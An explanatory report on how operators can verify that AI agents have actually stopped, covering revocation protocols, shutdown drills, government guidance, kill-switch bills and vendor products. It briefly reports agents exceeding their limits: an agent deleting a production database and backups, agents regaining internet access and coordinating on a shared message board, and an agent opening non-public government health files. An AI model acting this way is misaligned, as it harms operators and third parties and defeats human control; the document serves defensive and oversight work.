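Liu and colleagues tested VERA on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, running each 20 times. Thirteen of the combinations included an agent with more than one source of authority. In 320 cases, subtree revocation would have cut off a shared agent that still had another valid source, and VERA preserved the agent in all of them. Because each combination was repeated, the 320 cases represent far fewer distinct situations. On 200 random graphs, subtree revocation removed too many agents for 63.5 to 100 per cent of the selected delegations, depending on the selection method. The researchers describe these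 graphs as stress tests, so the percentages do not estimate rates in real businesses.

VERA's rule applies only when any one source of authority is enough. If Ana and Ben both had to approve the courier agent's work, a withdrawal by either of them should stop it. The rule also doesn't cover how the revocation reaches the services that need it. It determines which agents keep their authority, but not what happens to their existing tasks. When someone withdraws A → C, the courier agent correctly keeps its authority through Ben, but it may still have Ana's letters waiting to go out.

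Zhu and Wang deal with each of those letters separately. Each task has a record of every minimal combination of authorizations that would be enough for it, and of the combination it is using. For example, one letter might need authorization from either Ana or Ben, while another might need it from both.

After Ana withdraws, a letter that needs both her authorization and Ben's must stop. A letter that was using Ana's authorization can continue only if it switches to Ben's, which must be current and already sufficient for that letter. The switch can't change the remaining work or widen what the agent may do, and it produces a receipt that nobody can reuse. Tasks that the letter has started elsewhere don't switch automatically.

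This works well for continuing useful work when Ana has changed jobs. It is less suitable if she withdrew because the letters were wrong, since Ben's authorization could let work on a bad letter continue. The switch checks authorization again but doesn't require Ben's personal agreement, so the shop may want to ask him anyway.

### Seventeen test cases without a live provider

Zhu and Wang's test program produced the expected outcome in all 17 cases. Some cases were designed to show a weaker method failing, so this result does not mean that the program stopped 17 agents.

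In the main comparison, a worker process scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation, and then attempted the action anyway. The action took effect in both cases with cancellation alone, and in the one case that retired the authorization but had no fence. When the program added a fence, it rejected the action in both cases. Since the worker had scheduled the same action before the tests diverged, the difference came from the fence.

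The fence also held after a restart and against a process that had loaded its records before the withdrawal. Two cases with missing evidence correctly remained indeterminate. In another case, a task switched to a second valid authorization and continued.

The researchers then altered records of these runs to test whether a separate checking program would detect the changes. After each change, they recalculated the digital fingerprints that would otherwise have revealed it, so the checker had to find a contradiction in the events themselves. One change, for example, made a message appear to have been sent after the withdrawal. The checker rejected all 44 altered records.

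The result is encouraging for the protocol's logic, but the same two researchers designed the protocol, the cases and the alterations. If they overlooked a kind of error when designing the protocol, they probably left it out of the cases and alterations too. The program also didn't contact any outside service. Its "actions" were entries in a local record, and labels such as MCP and OAuth identified types of case, not working connections.

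The claim that the protocol works across several providers therefore depends on a mathematical proof. The proof assumes, among other things, that the list of services is complete, that no action can bypass a fence, and that providers record every message they send each other. If the shop forgets to list its mail provider, a verdict of "quiescent" doesn't cover email. A forgotten copy of the agent on a laptop is less of a problem, because the fence will reject its requests if they go through a listed service that can link them to Ana's authorization.

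A provider's report would also need to confirm that the fence is working, not just that the provider received the instruction. In the Keycloak experiment by Liu and colleagues, gateways kept letting requests through after a receiver had stored the revocation.

Zhu and Wang's protocol can never give a positive verdict for a provider that offers no evidence. Suppose the payment service gives the same replies whether it has dropped the refund or will pay it tomorrow. No program that checks only those replies can determine which is true.

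This probably applies to most outside services that a small shop uses today. An "indeterminate" verdict could still help the shop, because the missing report would show which provider to contact and which credential to revoke first.

### What simpler measures give up

Until providers can supply such reports, an operator can pass the stop down to sub-agents. In Lu's design for test environments, the surrounding software records the work that each agent starts or delegates and the permissions it uses. A shutdown controller uses those records to cancel the work, disable its schedules and revoke its access. This is more reliable than relying on the parent agent to stop its sub-agents, because the parent might crash first. An independent verifier checks for remaining processes, tasks and access, using records that neither the agents nor the shutdown software can alter.

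If the records are incomplete, this method may require the controller to stop unrelated work to be sure of reaching the right tasks, and Ben could lose his courier agent. Lu also notes that a successful check confirms only the conditions that the verifier examined.

A stop is harder to pass down when a sub-agent belongs to another company. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems by how much control their operators share. A company that governs every agent in a system can act on all of them. When several companies deploy agents under common rules, no single company can do so, and agents on the open internet have no central authority. The shop could send an A2A cancellation to a courier company's agent, but it would need an agreement with that company to make the stop binding.

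With a fixed lifespan, the sub-agent's permission expires at a set time unless the operator renews it, even if the sub-agent has lost its network connection to the shop. The drawbacks are that the sub-agent keeps its access until then, as with an unexpired access token, and that long jobs can be interrupted. A shorter lifespan ends access sooner but requires more renewals, and automatic renewal could keep a leftover sub-agent going indefinitely.

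Zhu and Wang count expiry as evidence of a stop only if the service uses a trustworthy clock, allows for a known amount of clock error, and applies the time limit to any work derived from the expired permission. The lifetime setting in Model Context Protocol's Tasks extension is not enough, because it determines when the server may discard a task but doesn't require the server to stop the work at that time.

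A third measure concerns tasks that start when an agent falls silent. Lu advises disabling these tasks before stopping the agent, but this leaves the agent running while the operator looks for them. If the operator revoked the payment credential first, neither the agent nor any waiting task that uses the same credential would be able to issue refunds during the search.

Some of these tasks are useful, such as one that alerts staff when the agent crashes. If the shop disables that alert, an employee has to watch for problems until the shutdown is complete. An agent with a fixed lifespan may also fall silent when its permission expires, perhaps at night when nobody is available to disable the waiting tasks. The shop can reduce this risk by making each waiting task's permission expire before the agent's.

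## Government guidance, draft laws and shutdown drills

Until providers can prove that a stop has worked, the shop needs a procedure it can carry out itself. On October 16, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for a related problem, agents that act outside their instructions while a company is training or testing them. Their guide calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI. A recent executive order told federal agencies to use the new term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

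The agencies wrote the guide mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as singling out agents "with reduced safeguards" that are not yet public. The practices may also apply to companies that deploy agents, such as the shop.

The guide builds on NIST's general advice for cybersecurity incidents, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It covers incidents in which the AI system is the source, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the guide defines a "control incident" as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on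 the task or on human oversight. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

An agent that deletes email after its owner told it to wait could fit this definition. A leftover runtime may not, because its actions are arguably instructed. If the deleted Railway worker had been an agent, for example, it would still have been doing the job its owner had once given it. An agent that follows instructions an attacker has hidden in a customer's email also falls outside the definition, because an attacker's instructions count as instructions under the guide. The shop needs to stop the agent in all of these cases, whether or not they fit the definition.

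| Stage | Practices | Advice that bears on shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff and organizational readiness | Limit agents' access; build ways to block or end their activity quickly; hold drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Testing and protecting the monitors | Watch the model, the software around it, the host and the network; keep agents away from monitors and logs |
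| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutting down undesired activity | Preserve logs and environments; stop affected runs automatically; pause similar agents; revoke credentials they accessed |
| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before resuming | Rebuild from verified copies; test the shutdown controls; replay the incident |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Notify every organization whose systems the agents compromised, even if it was not the final target |

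According to The Vanguard USA, the shutdown policies should also cover cases where a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. Nobody can then tell whether the agent is behaving well.

Before a restart, the operator should confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls all work, and senior leaders should be satisfied with the remaining risk. For training runs, the recovery must also not reinforce the behavior that caused the incident or make similar behavior harder to detect later.

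National Law Review predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. If so, they may matter to the shop even though they are voluntary.

### Stopping the agent without losing the evidence

Killing a process erases whatever it held only in memory, such as the last text it sent to the model, the reply, and requests still in progress. If the host then deletes the container, any files the agent saved only there are lost too. Responders can't reliably recover this data by running the agent again. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, which covers a May 2026 NIST workshop, reports that an AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce.

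Waiting also gives an agent time to keep acting. At the two actions a second used in the token example, the refund agent could take 1,200 more actions during ten minutes spent copying its memory. Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, warns in TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* that an AI system may have made thousands of decisions by the time a team investigates. Participants in the NIST workshop also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

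The guide calls for both preserving evidence and acting quickly. An automatic shutdown leaves little time to copy anything, so most of the evidence has to be in logs already, sent elsewhere by the agent as it works. The guide recommends time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's actions, including those that a control rejected.

The shop can avoid most of the conflict with the refund agent's shutdown by revoking the payment key first, because this leaves the process and its memory in place. The shop can then freeze the process, copy what it needs and end it.

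Poor evidence can also lead to an unnecessarily wide shutdown. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that an organization that cannot determine how far an incident reaches may suspend its entire system.

### An emergency stop for the refund agent

Suppose that the refund agent starts paying customers twice. Unlike a planned retirement, this calls for revoking access before settling the remaining work.

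| Step | Action | Check that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Revoke the payment key and any sessions opened with it, then the agent's other credentials | The payment service refuses a harmless test request with the old key, and its log shows no newly accepted refund |
| 2 | Switch off the supervisor and the schedules | No process has a start time later than the change |
| 3 | Freeze the control loop, tools, queue workers and sub-agents | The operating system lists each process as stopped, and their logs gain no new lines |
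| 4 | Copy the memory, files, queue and logs to storage the agent can't reach | An employee can open the copies, and their digital fingerprints match the originals |
| 5 | End the frozen processes and clear the queue | The process list contains none of them, and the queue server shows no connected workers |
| 6 | Search for other copies | No service records an attempt with an old credential for longer than the longest interval between scheduled runs |
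| 7 | Settle the refunds | Every payment matches one order, including payments the service had accepted before step 1 |
| 8 | Restart with new credentials | The new controls refuse a replay of the duplicate refunds, and a test stop works |

Disabling the supervisor comes before freezing the process because the supervisor could otherwise treat the frozen process as crashed. It would then kill the process, destroying the evidence, and start another.

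Freezing every known process also helps with the search, because none of them can then try the old payment key. If the payment service refuses a request with that key during the freeze, the request came from an undiscovered copy or from someone else who has the key. The network address in the log may show where to look. This works only if the payment service logs refused requests and lets the shop see them.

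Some small businesses won't have anyone who can freeze a process. They can instead kill it after step 1 and rely on records held by the payment service and the mail provider. Ariel Parnes, chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, recommends such records in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* because the receiving system writes them, not the agent. He advises treating an agent's own account of its actions as a claim.

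The copied memory needs protection because it may contain customers' emails and working keys for other services. National Law Review recommends reconciling the guide's advice on evidence with privacy and data-retention rules before an incident.

The replay in step 8 should send the recorded refund requests to the new controls, using a test payment account. Giving the original emails to the model again is a weaker test, because the model might not propose the duplicate refund again. Even a good replay tests only for failures that have already happened. For example, after OpenAI restarted its evaluations in July, its agents regained internet access through a different flaw.

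### Stand-down drills

An organization can test its procedure for shutting down AI agents before it needs to use it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this test a stand-down drill. The organization tells an agent to stand down, then checks that the agent can no longer access any systems and is no longer doing anything. The article recommends giving agents no access until the organization is sure they will stop.

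The article describes this as making sure agents will "obey an order to stop", but its two checks cover more than obedience. An agent would fail if its model agreed to stop but an orphaned thread then sent an email.

The refund agent's drill should begin when the agent is busy, because stopping an idle agent tests very little. The shop could use test accounts to set up the drill so that the payment tool is processing one refund, another is in the queue, the sub-agent is writing to the courier, and the next inbox check is two minutes away. An employee then orders the stop. A colleague tries each old credential from a separate computer and watches the payment service, mailbox and order database until well after the inbox check was due. The shop should record the time between the stop order and the last action that took effect.

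The same article recommends that organizations also run drills on groups of agents, since tests of single agents can miss what agents do together. It cites the OpenAI agents that shared a message board in July, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

A group drill for the shop would have two parts. In the first, the shop stops only the refund agent and checks that none of the other nine agents picks up the queued refunds or restarts the refund agent. The nine should also continue their own work, since a stop that halts supplier payments is too broad. In the second part, the shop stops all ten agents and checks that no queued message restarts any of them. Restarting the machines at the end would reveal any schedule or supervisor that brings an agent back.

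Passing a few drills is limited evidence that a stop works. A stop that fails one time in four still has about a 6 per cent chance of passing ten independent drills in a row. A test account may also lack the delays and queues of the real payment service. The shop should therefore repeat the drill after it adds a tool, a schedule or a new version of its framework.

### Who would have to build a switch

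Two US bills would require some form of off switch, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. Congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to halt them. A Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button" for shutting down AI systems.

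Neither proposal, as IT Brew describes it, would reliably stop a leftover runtime at a customer's site. If the developer halted its model, the refund agent's queue worker would still pay the refunds already queued, and its control loop might switch to another company's model. If the shop ran a downloaded model on its own computers, the developer probably couldn't reach it.

Halting a model could also interrupt service for every other customer who uses it. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the company's own chief information officer should have the authority to shut down someone else's AI in a company's software. Jason Rebholz, who runs the security company Evoke Security, calls a universal shutdown switch "near impossible to implement today" and compares it to shutting down the internet globally. He recommends that companies control their own agents and keep outside agents from abusing their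 systems. His objection applies less to requiring each developer to be able to halt its own systems, an ability OpenAI has tried to build for its research with Control Room.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but its duties don't apply yet. Providers will have to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can halt them in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. A button that leaves a worker process running arguably doesn't meet this requirement, because the duty covers the whole system and not only its model. However, an ordinary refund agent is probably not a high-risk system.

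### Whether the switch is the main problem

Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who formerly led machine-learning ethics at X, thinks the demand for a big off switch lets the industry avoid a structural problem. Zee News quotes her as saying that agents get "tools and credentials they do not need". In the same report, mathematician Cathy O'Neil blames OpenAI's "bad design" for the July incident and objects to treating the agent as the culprit. Both arguments are compatible with having an off switch, and Chowdhury also wants companies to have effective shutdown capabilities.

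The case of PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, supports her point about access. In May 2026, an agent there ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database and its backups. The company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*. Requiring approval for deletions might have prevented the loss, while an off switch would have helped only if someone had noticed the problem in time to use it.

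Official advice for companies that use agents also focuses on access. CISA (2026) announced joint guidance in May from agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The version published by the Australian Signals Directorate, a co-author, tells organizations to consider handling repetitive tasks in other ways that may carry less risk than an agent. In October, NIST staff and a co-author published ten principles for agent identity, which include keeping an agent's access minimal, temporary and revocable, and keeping records of its actions that it can't alter. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST acknowledges current technology doesn't fully meet all ten.

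Supporters of a shutdown switch can reply that some agents need dangerous access to do their jobs. Restricting the refund agent's access enough to stop it from ever paying the wrong customer would also make it useless. "The whole point is you should be able to turn something off," industry analyst Ray Wang told IT Brew, though he admitted that it isn't easy.

A spending limit shows why the shop needs both. If the payment service refuses anything beyond $2,000 a day, a faulty agent issuing two $40 refunds a second reaches the limit after 50 refunds, in 25 seconds. Nobody is likely to find and press a switch that quickly. But if the agent makes one wrong refund an hour, it stays under the limit, and the mistakes continue until someone notices them and stops the agent.

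### What commercial switches claim to stop

CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, launched AI Kill Switch in November 2026. According to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, the company claims that security teams can use the product to shut down an agent where it runs, block it from launching again and cut off its access to their network.

If these claims hold, the product covers both the process and the restart, where many of the earlier shutdown attempts failed. The claims don't include revoking tokens at outside services or recalling work those services have accepted. A forgotten copy of the agent on a laptop or rented server that CrowdStrike's software doesn't cover would presumably keep running with the same credentials.

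Microsoft's option to disable an agent's identity withdraws the agent's access but does not stop its process. A company that can also stop the process would do well to use both controls.

JetStream Security, another vendor, says its product can isolate a single agent and reboot or regenerate it while the rest of the system keeps running. In IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, co-founder Jared Phipps compares shutting down everything to closing an assembly plant because one machine had a fault. He says most rogue agents are stuck in a loop that wastes model calls. Rebooting may well fix that, but it won't help an agent whose instructions are wrong, and it may erase evidence of what went wrong.

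Parnes told Cybernews that stopping an agent is easier than knowing which one to stop in time and proving afterward what it did. Similarly, in a survey by the monitoring vendor WanAware, also reported by IT Brew, nine in ten IT leaders said they could root out rogue agents, but only 26 per cent thought they could measure an agent's impact within minutes. Parnes's company and WanAware both sell products related to this problem, and the survey measured confidence, not performance.

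### The Medicare portal and late notices

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10. Parnes counts 84 days from the breach to the notice, which puts the breach on June 18. OpenAI took at least 44 of those days to learn of the breach and at least ten more to report it. Better monitoring would shorten the first delay, and a deadline for notifying victims would shorten the second.

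A victim may lose evidence if it is notified late. Parnes writes that organizations typically keep logs for 90 days, so one with that policy would have had six days left to save its records of June 18. He also reports that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, and by then 90-day logs would have expired.

People whose records are on a government portal can't inspect the agent that opened them, so they have to trust the company's account and the government's ability to check it. Once the logs are gone, the government may also have to take the company's word for which files the agent opened and whether it has stopped. NIST said its practices could reinforce public confidence in AI development, according to ExecutiveGov, but prompt notices would probably do more than a published list of practices.

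The guide tells companies to notify affected parties, but it is voluntary. It advises revoking only credentials "under the organization's control", as Parnes points out, so victims have to revoke any others themselves, which they can't do until they know about the incident. A separate Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. A deadline that starts when a company learns of a breach would not help with the weeks before that.

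Reports of near-misses could help other operators prepare. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes a common format that records the agent's task, the limit it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. It cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorized actions outside the exercise in 10 of 122 runs, with no resulting harm found. The institute had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so this isn't a failure rate for products. For shutdown, the containment entry would be most useful if it gave the times of the stop order and the agent's last action, and the check that confirmed the agent had stopped.
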